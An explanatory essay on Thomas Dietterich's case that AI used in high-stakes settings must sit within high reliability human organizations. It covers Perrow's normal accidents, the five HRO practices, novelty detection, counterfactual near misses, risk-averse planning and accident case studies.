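# Thomas Dietterich's case that high-stakes AI requires high reliability human organizations

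## What is Dietterich's argument, and where did it come from?

Thomas Dietterich is a professor emeritus of computer science at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, from 2014 to 2016 and won the 2025 Feigenbaum Prize for applied AI, according to Princeton University's notice of his May 2026 talk there, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*

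Since 2018, Dietterich has argued that when an AI system's errors could be catastrophic, the system and the people around it must together work as a high reliability organization (HRO). Organizational researchers use this term for an organization that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Dietterich holds that better software alone is not enough, and that nobody should deploy the AI if the people cannot meet this standard. He started from a problem about software and then turned to organizations for the remedy.

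### The problem of the incomplete model

Dietterich was already thinking about parts of the problem in April 2014, when he spoke to the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* describes his interest in "mixed autonomy" systems, which act alone but consult a human operator on difficult decisions. The main challenge is getting the machine to recognize that a decision is difficult, and Dietterich was by then researching how to give machines models of their own competence. He also thought that autonomous drones might follow the rules of engagement more consistently than drones with human pilots, but that criminals might get hold of them and that violations of a ban would be hard to detect.

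Dietterich set out the problem in full in his AAAI presidential address, which he gave in Phoenix on February 14, 2016 and published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Progress in vision, speech and reasoning was encouraging governments and companies to use AI where mistakes can kill people or lose large sums of money. He discussed five such applications: self-driving cars, robotic surgical assistants, automated stock trading, control of the electrical power grid, and autonomous weapons. Speed is part of the danger in some of these, such as trading programs, which act too fast for a human to check each trade and step in. He also discussed defense analyst Paul Scharre's worry that a single flaw in autonomous weapons, copied across an entire robot force, could send all the robots against the wrong targets.

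Dietterich asked that a high-stakes system be robust to five kinds of trouble:

- errors by its human operators;
- badly specified goals, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible and the car, taking the order literally, breaks the law or injures pedestrians;
- cyberattack;
- errors in the system's model of the world;
- features of the world that the model leaves out.

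The rest of the address deals with the last two. Dietterich divided the system's uncertainty into known unknowns, which are uncertain features of the world that its model includes, and unknown unknowns, which are features that its model leaves out. For example, a diagnostic program that assigns probabilities to forty diseases is handling known unknowns. If a patient has a forty-first disease, that disease is an unknown unknown, and the program will divide the probability among the forty in its model.

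Why not simply build a complete model? Dietterich gave two reasons. To begin with, nobody can model everything. AI researchers have long had names for the two directions in which the attempt fails. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action: a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs there to be no potato in the tailpipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. The other reason is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because of a relation that Dietterich offered as a rough summary of the theory of machine learning:

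error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

A model of every aspect of the world would be so complex that, by this relation, it would need an enormous amount of data to keep its error rate low. He concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model. More data weakens the second reason for this conclusion but does little to weaken the first, since the list of things that could stop a car from starting is endless.

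Standard engineering practice can make matters worse, because designers usually have a system search for the plan its model rates best. That plan often lies at the edge of what the model permits, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Dietterich contrasted this with living things, which survive with poor models because they have redundant parts and form diverse populations. He then described eight technical ideas, including detecting anomalies and planning for the worst outcomes.

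He did not pursue the first item on his list, operator error. He acknowledged that in surgery and weapons systems the human and the computer form a joint agent, but he set the matter aside and never mentioned HROs. Yet his position on weapons already required something like them. He opposed using these weapons on the battlefield until someone could give strong guarantees for the "combined human-robot system", and he thought a treaty banning them would be safer. Such a guarantee has to cover the humans in the system, and none of his eight ideas was a method for obtaining one.

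### Perrow's pessimism and the Berkeley reply

Sociologists had been arguing since the 1980s over whether people can run dangerous technology without disaster. Charles Perrow began the argument with his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident combined four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could have handled any of the four separately, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted.

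Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces such events to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. The other is tight coupling, where processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, and in such a system small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards, however hard people try to prevent it. Perrow called the result a normal accident, even though it may be very rare.

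Perrow also thought tight coupling and complexity make contradictory demands on management. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is complex, only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so control has to be local. Perrow doubted that an organization could be centralized and decentralized at once. Where the possible catastrophe was large enough, he recommended abandoning the system, scaling it back sharply or redesigning it.

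Dietterich paraphrases Perrow more loosely in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the three-page note that contains the second half of his case. He attributes to Perrow the view that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops. Feedback loops are only one of eight marks of complexity in Perrow's scheme, and the paraphrase omits tight coupling. The omission matters for AI because, on Perrow's account, a complicated AI system whose output people can check at leisure is at much less risk of such an accident than one that trades shares in milliseconds.

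Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow with a series of studies that began in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they started from organizations that could have failed disastrously but had not. They studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. (Dietterich's note lists the power grid instead of air traffic control, but his later slides list air traffic control.) The researchers relied on intensive case studies because they did not yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire. None of these organizations could safely learn by trial and error, because the first error might be disastrous.

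In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five practices, which Dietterich took over:

- Preoccupation with failure. Members assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet seen, so they study every error and every near miss, an event that did no harm but would have done under slightly different circumstances. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, gives the case of a sailor who reported a lost tool. The report grounded all the aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation for it.
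- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. The organization keeps people of different backgrounds around so that someone will offer a second explanation of an odd event. Dietterich told Marion Neumann in *AI Profiles* (2019) that in operating rooms the nurses are often the first to detect a problem. At Three Mile Island it took a newcomer, arriving some two hours into the accident, to supply the insight that saved the rest of the core.
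- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always maintains situational awareness, an up-to-date grasp of the state of the system, its surroundings and the team. This depends on information getting through. The carriers in Roberts's account used twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprise and practice improvising. A fire crew that finds hazardous chemicals in what looked like an ordinary garage fire has to reorganize its whole response on the spot, and it will do so better if it has practiced forming new teams.
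- Under-specification of structures. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant knowledge, reports of anomalies travel throughout the organization, and anyone may halt operations. Hospitals that have adopted the idea let any member of a surgical team stop an operation on noticing a problem.

Dietterich has used two names for the fifth practice. In the note, he called it "under-specification of structures", the 1999 term. In his slides for a 2019 workshop in Canberra, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he called it "deference to expertise", the name Weick and Sutcliffe had since adopted, and he kept that name in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021). The emphasis shifts slightly with the name, from how reports travel and who may call a halt to who decides in a crisis.

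This practice is also the most direct answer to Perrow's dilemma. Roberts reports that the three organizations made decisions hierarchically during routine work, but let the people with expertise decide, whatever their rank, when the pace increased. If that is right, an organization can be centralized and decentralized at different times, which Perrow had thought unlikely. Whether the Berkeley group refuted him is still in dispute.

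Organizational researchers call the five practices together "mindful organizing", meaning the everyday work by which a team notices and handles the unexpected. In the 1999 paper, mindfulness meant a rich awareness of detail combined with the capacity to act on it. The researchers chose the word "organizing" because they think people have to keep producing reliability and can lose it. Roberts regrets that "HRO" has become a marketing label, and Weick warned that treating it as a catchword suggests an organization can earn the title and move on. Dietterich makes the same proposal in different words in the note, where he asks for combined human-machine systems that carry out the five practices.

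### From the *Vincennes* to the note

Dietterich found this literature through Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on weapons. He credits it in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), a version of the note for a wider readership, especially its discussion of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. Aegis is an autonomous ship defense system. In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft, although the airliner's transponder was transmitting, and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. As Dietterich retells Scharre's account, the Navy responded by completely overhauling the training of Aegis crews and adopting many HRO practices. Scharre concluded that only an HRO can safely use an autonomous weapon system, and Dietterich extended this conclusion to AI in every high-risk setting.

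The case probably struck Dietterich because the address had left him needing a guarantee for the human-robot system, and the Navy had tried to improve the human half. The case is weaker as evidence, since he gives no figures for Aegis accidents or close calls before and after the reforms. It shows that the Navy thought HRO practices worth adopting, but not how much they helped. The diagnosis is also contested. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), traces the *Vincennes* disaster back to the years when contractors were designing the software with little input from the sailors who would use it. On his account the trouble began with the developer, whereas Dietterich's remedy is aimed mainly at the organization that deploys an AI system.

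Dietterich posted the note in November 2018. *Frontiers of Computer Science* published it online on December 3 and in print in an issue dated January 31, 2019. He returned to the subject in the Canberra slides of August 2019. According to his own list, *Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich*, he did so again in an August 2021 lecture in Beijing titled "Toward High-Reliability Artificial Intelligence".

In his slides for *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he still cites the 1999 paper for the value of counting anomalies and near misses, but he adds two ideas from safety research. One is Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a control problem, in which managers, regulators and elected officials must keep a system stable against disturbances such as budget cuts. The other is David Woods's view that a resilient system is "poised to adapt". That year he also served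 on a National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems. At a webinar on the committee's report, he called for "both automated and human organizational processes" to deal with novelty, as Frueh (2025) describes in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*.

### The argument step by step

Dietterich never numbers his premises. Put together, the address and the note yield an argument of roughly this form:

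1. Organizations are starting to use AI systems where an error could kill people or do catastrophic damage. (Empirical.)
2. No AI system has a complete and correct model of the world, so any system in long use will meet situations that its model leaves out. (Partly a point of logic, partly empirical.)
3. People surround every AI system, setting its goals and deciding when to trust it, and powerful technology magnifies their mistakes. (Empirical.)
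4. Some organizations run complex and hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, and they owe this record to the five practices. (Empirical.)
5. The practices will also work in teams that include AI systems, and nothing less than high reliability will prevent catastrophic errors there. (Empirical.)
6. Nobody should deploy a technology in a setting where they cannot prevent catastrophic errors. (A value judgment.)

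Dietterich concludes that in high-risk settings, the AI system and the people around it must work together as a high-reliability organization (HRO), and that nobody should deploy the system where they cannot.

The first three premises are fairly safe. The argument is more likely to fail at the fourth or fifth. The fourth makes a claim about safety records and another about their cause, and the claim about cause is much harder to establish. The fifth requires the practices to be necessary, but case studies of successful organizations can show at most that those organizations used them.

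If Perrow was right and the fourth premise is false, the case for caution becomes stronger, but Dietterich's remedy fails. Perrow and Dietterich both think that some systems should not run at all, but they use different tests. Perrow judges by the structure of the technology, while Dietterich thinks a dangerous technology may be acceptable if one organization runs it and unacceptable if another does.

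Dietterich draws three lessons in the note. First, designers should aim for combined human-machine systems that function as HROs, with AI systems that help carry out the five practices. Second, nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding human organization cannot achieve high reliability. Third, AI systems should continuously monitor the human team for threats to reliability, such as overconfidence and complacency, and be able to halt operations when they detect one.

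## How can an AI system notice and survive what its designers did not foresee?

Dietterich's note had little room to explain how AI systems could help carry out the five HRO practices. In Canberra, Dietterich went into detail, saying that an autonomous system must keep track of the situation, detect anomalies and near misses, explain them, and find a way around the problem.

### Keeping track and measuring surprise

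A system rarely observes the state of the world directly. A pump controller, for example, receives a flow reading and has to infer from it whether a valve is open. So it keeps a probability for every possible state and revises these probabilities as readings arrive. This takes two models. The sensor model, P(o | s), gives the probability of observation o when the state is s. The dynamics model, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a will turn state s into state s′. The system then repeats a loop:

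1. It takes an observation and reweights the states by how well each one predicted it: P(s | o) ∝ P(o | s) P(s).
2. It chooses an action a.
3. It predicts the next state: P(s′ | o, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) P(s | o), summing over the current states s.
4. It predicts the next observation: P(o′ | o, a) = Σ P(o′ | s′) P(s′ | o, a), summing over the next states s′.

Kalman filters and particle filters, standard tools in navigation and robotics, run versions of this loop. The anomaly score of the next observation is −log P(o′ | o, a). An observation that the system predicted with certainty scores 0. The score rises as the predicted probability falls, and an observation with a very high score is an anomaly.

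Suppose the controller has just ordered the valve to open, and its models give a 99 percent chance that the valve is open and a 1 percent chance that it is stuck. With natural logarithms, the scores might look like this:

| Reading | Probability if open | Probability if stuck | Predicted probability | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flow | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.941 | 0.06 |
| Low flow | 0.049 | 0.949 | 0.058 | 2.85 |
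| Backward flow | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

A low reading raises the probability of a stuck valve from 1 percent to about 16 percent. The model includes stuck valves, so this is a known unknown, and the loop handles it. Backward flow does not change the probabilities, because it is equally unlikely in both states. The high score is the only sign that the model leaves something out, perhaps a second pump pushing water the other way.

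A low score is much less informative. An unmodeled fault that produces a normal reading scores 0.06, like any other normal reading. The patient with the forty-first disease will likewise go undetected if the symptoms resemble those of one of the forty.

### How well detectors have worked

A flow reading with three possible values is easy to score, but a photograph is much harder because the system must first learn which of the many patterns in an image matter.

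Dietterich's group at Oregon State ran into this problem with stream insects, which scientists count to judge the health of the water. The group trained a vision system to sort the insects into 54 categories, with about 90 percent accuracy. But a net dipped in a stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier had no category for "none of these". Training had divided all possible images among the 54 categories, so the system had to label a twig as some insect. The group tried rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence. Dietterich reported in his address that the equal error rate was more than 20 percent, meaning that at the setting where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than a fifth of the known insects as novel and accepted more than a fifth of the novel objects as known.

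The group then tried putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. In one test, they trained the detector on the letters A and B and checked whether it flagged C to Z. It beat a method based on the classifier's confidence, but it raised false alarms on 50 percent of the As and Bs when set to miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters. A team that investigated every alarm, as a high reliability organization should, would spend much of its time on ordinary As and Bs.

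Can anyone at least guarantee how many novelties a detector will miss? Measuring the miss rate seems to require labeled examples of novelties, and nobody has those in advance. In his 2021 talk, Dietterich described a way around this using unlabeled data from the field that has some novelties mixed in. Let p be the share of novelties in the field data, and let F be the share of a group of items that score below the alarm threshold. Then:

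F(novel) = [F(field) − (1 − p) × F(known)] / p

For example, suppose that 10 percent of field items are novel, and that 95 percent of known items and 86 percent of all field items score below the threshold. Known items account for 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 of those 86 percentage points. The remaining half point must come from novel items, which make up 10 percent of the data, so the detector misses 0.5 / 10 = 5 percent of them.

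Dividing by p magnifies sampling errors when novelties are rare. The amount of data needed grows with 1/p², so detecting novelties that turn up once in 10,000 items takes a million times as much data as detecting those that turn up once in ten. The guarantee also covers only novelties like those already in the field data, whereas an HRO worries most about the failure that has never happened. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, including Dietterich, acknowledge in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* that no algorithm comes with a guarantee under general assumptions.

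### Detecting the absence of the familiar

By 2022 the best detectors of novel images relied on deep neural networks, and their success was puzzling. A network trained to classify images computes a score, called a logit, for each class it has learned. The simplest good detector flags an image as novel when the highest logit is low. More principled methods, which measure how far an image lies from the training examples in the network's internal features, did much worse. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the highest-logit method scored 0.757 and a leading distance method scored 0.540.

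Dietterich and Guyer explained the gap by where the network places novel images. Training pulls the known classes outward into separate clusters, while most novel images stay near the middle, rather than far from all the training data as one would expect, because they activate fewer of the features the network has learned. In one experiment, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and novel images about six. Dietterich and Guyer concluded that the detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. To test this, they blurred the main object in each picture to find out which features depended on it. Features that normally respond to a known object accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty scores of 857 pictures of novel objects.

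In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) gives the example of an elephant with wings, which a network will still classify as an elephant because all the elephant features are there and wings don't affect the elephant score. A network may likewise miss an unknown machine parked beside a familiar car. A detector can also make the opposite error and flag a familiar object as new when something hides it. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the detector's score fell from 0.67 to 0.54, which is little better than guessing. Networks can also confidently mistake a new category for a similar known one, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

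The finding matters beyond image classifiers. An anomaly score can only measure how unusual an input is in terms of the features the system represents, so a system with no feature for wings cannot flag an input because of its wings. Detectors are needed because the system's model is incomplete, but the same gaps in the model limit what a detector can find.

Broader training helps an AI system notice things that are new to it. When Dietterich and Guyer added 80 more classes to the training data, the CIFAR-100 score rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Developers train foundation models on much broader data still. Dietterich argued in 2024 that such a model can represent nearly everything its designers know about. A Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric skateboard, might still be new to the model, but the model should have the features to tell it apart from other vehicles.

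Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, called AI methods for anomaly detection "mature" but said that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. This assessment is hard to check without agreed tests. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee that included Dietterich, found that the field still needs benchmark data sets for novelty detection.

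Unfamiliar inputs have also continued to cause mistakes in broadly trained models. In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 87 on familiar kinds of images and 59 on the hardest unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the gap may have changed.

### Near misses

An event can be improbable (an anomaly) without almost causing harm (a near miss), and vice versa. If a car follows too closely every day, a detector that learns from the car's record will learn to classify this as normal.

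Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of near miss, one of which involves a known hazard. Designers list the hazardous states, put a safety margin around each, and fit sensors that detect when the system enters a margin, for example by coming too close to another object or braking very hard.

The other kind of near miss is counterfactual, and a system can have one without entering any safety margin. Suppose a self-driving car must stay at least 2 meters from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car checks its record and registers no problem, although it kept the 2-meter gap only because the pedestrian jumped.

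In Canberra, Dietterich defined this kind of near miss by supposing that the state or the action had been different a few steps earlier. The system has had a near miss if that change would have led to a state s′ far worse than the actual state s, so that U(s′) ≪ U(s) for a utility function U.

Working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped requires a causal model, because the record contains only the history in which the pedestrian did. If pedestrians usually jump clear of fast cars, the records will contain fast approaches followed by safe gaps, and a system that learns only this correlation will wrongly predict that fast approaches are safe. A causal model represents the jump as an effect of seeing the car, and the gap as partly an effect of the jump. The system can then remove the jump, hold everything else fixed and recompute the gap. Dietterich names Judea Pearl's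 theory of causality as the formal basis for such calculations.

The Canberra definition needs a limit on the size of the change but sets none. On a two-lane road, one turn of the wheel could cause a collision with any oncoming car, so without a limit, ordinary driving would count as a near miss. Someone has to decide which alternatives were likely enough to matter. In the pedestrian's case, that means estimating how often people fail to look up.

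In his April 2025 slides, Dietterich calls counterfactual near misses "unstudied" and suggests them as a thesis topic. This lack of research also affects regulation, because a company cannot report near misses that its cars record as safe driving. Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Frueh quotes on the National Academies report, called for transparent reporting of safety incidents, including near misses.

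### Finding the cause

An alarm does not identify its cause, which could be a broken sensor, a stuck valve, or an outside agent that the designers never considered. In 2019, Dietterich complained that existing explanations of alarms were purely statistical. A bank's system could show that it flagged a purchase because the amount was unusually large for that customer, but not that the customer had just bought a house and was furnishing it.

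Dietterich had one working example of a better approach, from a network of more than 500 automated weather stations in Africa. Suppose a station reports a combination of temperature and humidity that rarely occurs. One of the two sensors is probably broken, but the combination alone does not show which. The system therefore computes anomaly scores for several views of the data: each sensor's readings over time, the two sensors together, and the station compared with its neighbors. It then searches for the set of working and broken sensors that best explains all the scores. If the temperature readings look normal over time, the humidity sensor is probably at fault.

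This kind of diagnosis works because the list of possible causes is short and complete. Dietterich's 2025 slides call for a causal model of the whole system to find a cause that nobody has listed, along with the ability to form new hypotheses about which components contributed. Repairs also vary in difficulty. Engineers can handle a new category of object by collecting pictures of it and retraining the detector, but a new kind of hazard may require new sensors and variables before the system can represent it.

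### Acting on a model that may be wrong

Until someone finds and repairs the fault, the system has to act on a model that may be wrong. Dietterich's main suggestion is to plan cautiously, a term he defines precisely in the address.

Planners usually maximize the expected total reward, which can hide disasters. A conservation policy might have a good average result even though the species goes extinct in a quarter of the trials. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent at level α = 0.1. In an example from Dietterich's address, the initial policy has a CVaR of 3.06. Switching to the policy that maximizes CVaR raises this to 3.94 but loses a significant share of the highest rewards.

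This protects against bad luck, but not yet against an inaccurate model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) connected the two problems in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* by considering an adversary who multiplies the model's probability of each possible next state by some factor. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any sequence of events must not exceed a fixed budget. The researchers proved that the policy with the highest CVaR at level α also does best against an adversary with a budget of 1/α.

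A one-step example shows why. Policy A yields a reward of 8 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while policy B always yields 6. A has the higher average, 7.2, but its worst tenth of outcomes averages 0, so B has the higher CVaR at α = 0.1. An adversary with a budget of 10 can multiply A's 10 percent chance of failure by 10, making failure certain, but cannot change B's reward. Against this adversary, A is worth 0 and B is worth 6, which are also their CVaR values.

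They agree at other levels too. With a budget of 2, the adversary can raise A's chance of failure only to 20 percent, so A is worth 6.4, which is still more than B. A and B tie at a budget of 2.5, which corresponds to α = 0.4. Choosing α therefore amounts to judging how wrong the model's probabilities might be.

As Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, this protection covers only events that already have some probability in the model. The adversary multiplies probabilities, so an event with probability zero stays at zero. If the model leaves out the potato in the tailpipe, the adversary cannot add it, however large its budget. Dietterich classed CVaR among the methods for known unknowns in the address, but in the note recommended reducing "down-side risk" for robustness to model error in general. A cautious policy may happen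 to avoid dangers that nobody modeled, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Finding the best policy has also proved harder than expected. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that plans one step at a time while tracking the remaining risk level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that such methods can produce an inferior policy, however finely they divide the risk levels. Godbout and Durand found that the calculation can overstate how well a policy does in its worst cases, which is a dangerous error. They recommend training a policy for one chosen risk level instead of a single policy for all levels. The equivalence between CVaR and planning against an adversary still holds.

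Dietterich's other protection is to build systems from ensembles of diverse models, so that a critical error in one model does not determine the decision. HROs similarly include people of different backgrounds. His best example in the address is SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic puzzles. It solved 92 percent of 1,490 problems within the time limit, while the best single solver solved 80 percent.

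But an ensemble of image classifiers, unlike a logic solver, cannot check whether its answer is right. If its models learn similar features, they may also all miss the elephant's wings. Dietterich and Guyer therefore argue that ensembles must vary the features themselves to improve detection substantially.

### Are the grades out of date?

In Canberra, and again in 2021, Dietterich graded autonomous AI on the four jobs. He gave it an A for situational awareness, a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions.

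The A grade still seems fair where engineers can supply good sensor and dynamics models, as they can for many machines. It was always too generous for systems that must learn those models from video, a difficulty Dietterich raised in the same talk. The B should now be split into two grades, because anomaly detection has improved since 2021, by Dietterich's own account, while work on counterfactual near misses would have deserved a much lower grade in 2025.

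Dietterich's assessment is partly out of date. A general-purpose language model can readily suggest that a customer who buys a sofa, a bed and three lamps has moved house, which the statistical methods of 2019 could not do. Testing that suggestion still requires a causal model or further evidence.

The F for improvisation is the most dated of the four grades. Dietterich defined improvisation as problem solving that extends the system's model or works outside it. AI planners at the time mostly searched among actions that their designers had listed. General-purpose models now write new code and devise plans that nobody listed in advance.

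They may not do so reliably enough for hazardous work. Dietterich warned in 2024 that the knowledge these models learn may be unreliable. A researcher quoted in the trade magazine Lab Manager said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent performance, but safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. By that standard, an improvised repair that works 97 percent of the time is still a gamble, like policy A.

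## How should people and AI share the work, and who may stop it?

Even an AI system that detects every anomaly can contribute to a disaster if the people around it misunderstand it. In Canberra, Dietterich went through the jobs of a high reliability organization a second time and asked how people and an AI system could do them together.

### A shared picture of the situation

A team has a shared mental model when its members have the same understanding of the situation and of what each of them knows. Dietterich described several ways machines undermine it. An ordinary autopilot does not receive instructions from air traffic control, so the co-pilot must enter each change of route. That work is heaviest in crowded airspace, where the co-pilot most needs to watch other things. A machine can also report too little about what it is doing, or bury the important facts under hundreds of minor alarms.

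Dietterich's remedy is an AI system that tracks what each user knows and tailors its messages accordingly. Users also need to understand the system well enough to predict its behavior. In 2021 he added that they must know which version they are using and when its developers last retrained it.

He supported this with a list of accidents. Official investigators examined three of them in detail, and their findings correct him on several points.

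Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. Dietterich says the autopilot compensated for ice without the pilots' knowledge until it no longer could, then returned control to them. But the pilots knew about the ice. Six minutes before they lost control, the first officer remarked on "lots of ice", according to *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The ice hardly affected the aircraft. The captain had reduced engine power to slow down for landing, and the autopilot trimmed the nose upward as the speed fell. At 131 knots a stall warning shook the control column, the autopilot disconnected, and the captain pulled the column back, which stalled the wing. The instruments had shown the danger in time, but neither pilot responded. The NTSB also found that the speed display lacked an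 amber warning band, and that an earlier audible warning might have alerted them.

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, and ten sailors died. Dietterich says the crew thought one slider controlled both engines when it controlled only one, but this was only part of the cause. A sailor slowed only the port propeller because the two throttles were not linked, which made the ship turn faster to port. A sailor had also accidentally transferred the steering to another station, so the helmsman thought the steering had failed. According to the official findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the touch-screen controls made such errors more likely. The findings also show that the destroyer was overtaking the tanker, whereas Dietterich's slide describes the tanker as an oncoming ship. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate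 Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) traces the collision to the Navy's poor oversight of the ship.

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Dietterich describes a new Patriot crew that trusted unfamiliar equipment and had lost radio contact with other teams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) instead describes a fully trained crew, but reports that their training contributed to the accident because it taught them to react quickly and trust the system and did not focus on identifying false alarms. The Patriot computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the computer's criteria were very broad and the jet's identification signal was not working.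 The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

These accidents support Dietterich's claim that people and machines fail together when their pictures of the situation differ, but they give less support to his remedy. None of the reports attributes the accident to machine learning, and simpler measures such as an audible warning, linked throttles or better training might have prevented them. Colgan is his best case, because the display showed the facts and the pilots did not take them in. A system that tracked the pilots' attention might have noticed this, but a low-speed alarm could have warned them without tracking their attention.

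### Planning together and choosing who decides

When a team has to improvise, Dietterich recommends mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program build a plan together and either can make the next change. His main example is MAPGEN, which NASA staff used to schedule the daily work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The user of such a planner can request a complete plan, ask the program to fit in a few chosen activities, or sketch part of the plan and leave the rest to the program. If the user moves an activity from morning to afternoon, the program changes the other activities as little as possible and checks that the plan still meets every constraint. The user can also relax a constraint, or make a provisional decision until a weather forecast arrives.

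People can thus propose ideas outside the program's model, but the program can check them only against the limits in its model. MAPGEN's users also had hours to work on a plan, whereas the Colgan pilots had less than half a minute between the stall warning and the crash.

Dietterich also wants the AI system to model the expertise of each team member, including its own, and to route each decision to whoever is best able to make it. When Neumann asked him whether the human or the AI should be in charge, he doubted this was the right question. He said the team could delegate an action to the AI, but the human leader would keep the moral responsibility for it. Leaders can therefore be responsible for decisions they handed over because they were less able to judge them. In the Patriot case, other units had a wider view of the airspace, but the battery could contact them only through a radio relay.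 Routing therefore also has to take account of who can answer in time, not only who knows most.

Leaders can delegate more sensibly if they know in advance how the system is likely to behave. In 2021, Dietterich presented a way to forecast this, which he had developed with Jesse Hostetler. For an 80 percent forecast, it works roughly as follows:

1. Run the system many times in simulation and learn a range of likely results for each moment, given the starting situation.
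2. Run it another 99 times and record how far each run strays outside the range at its worst moment.
3. Sort these 99 distances from smallest to largest, and widen the range by the 80th.

A new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has an 80 percent chance of staying within the widened range throughout. In a simulation of invasive trees spreading along a river, the widened ranges met their target in all 16 tests, and the original ranges met it in none. But the 80 percent is an average over starting situations like those in the simulations, and Dietterich noted that a guarantee for each individual situation is mathematically impossible. The average guarantee does not hold in a truly novel situation, where a leader most needs the forecast.

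He gave human-AI teams the same grades in 2019 and 2021:

| Job | AI alone | Human-AI team | His comment on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | A | C | Poor interfaces and communication |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C | Some work on user feedback |
| Explaining them | D | D | Only basic techniques |
| Improvising solutions | F | D | Mixed-initiative planning |

Including people raises the grade for improvisation but lowers the grade for situational awareness, because the machine's estimate has to reach them before they can use it. The C for awareness looks outdated where the problem is a clumsy interface, since people can now question a language model in ordinary words. But that only helps someone who thinks to ask, and neither Colgan pilot realized anything was wrong until the stall warning.

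### Where Dietterich would not deploy AI

Dietterich has stated his deployment rule with varying strictness. In the mildest version, which appears in the note, he opposes using AI where it is "impossible" for the surrounding organization to achieve high reliability, but he ends the note by asking that only organizations that maintain high reliability use it at all. In his Canberra slides, he rules out deployment "unless we can ensure" that the organization is highly reliable. The strictest of these versions requires the organization to show that it is reliable before it starts using AI.

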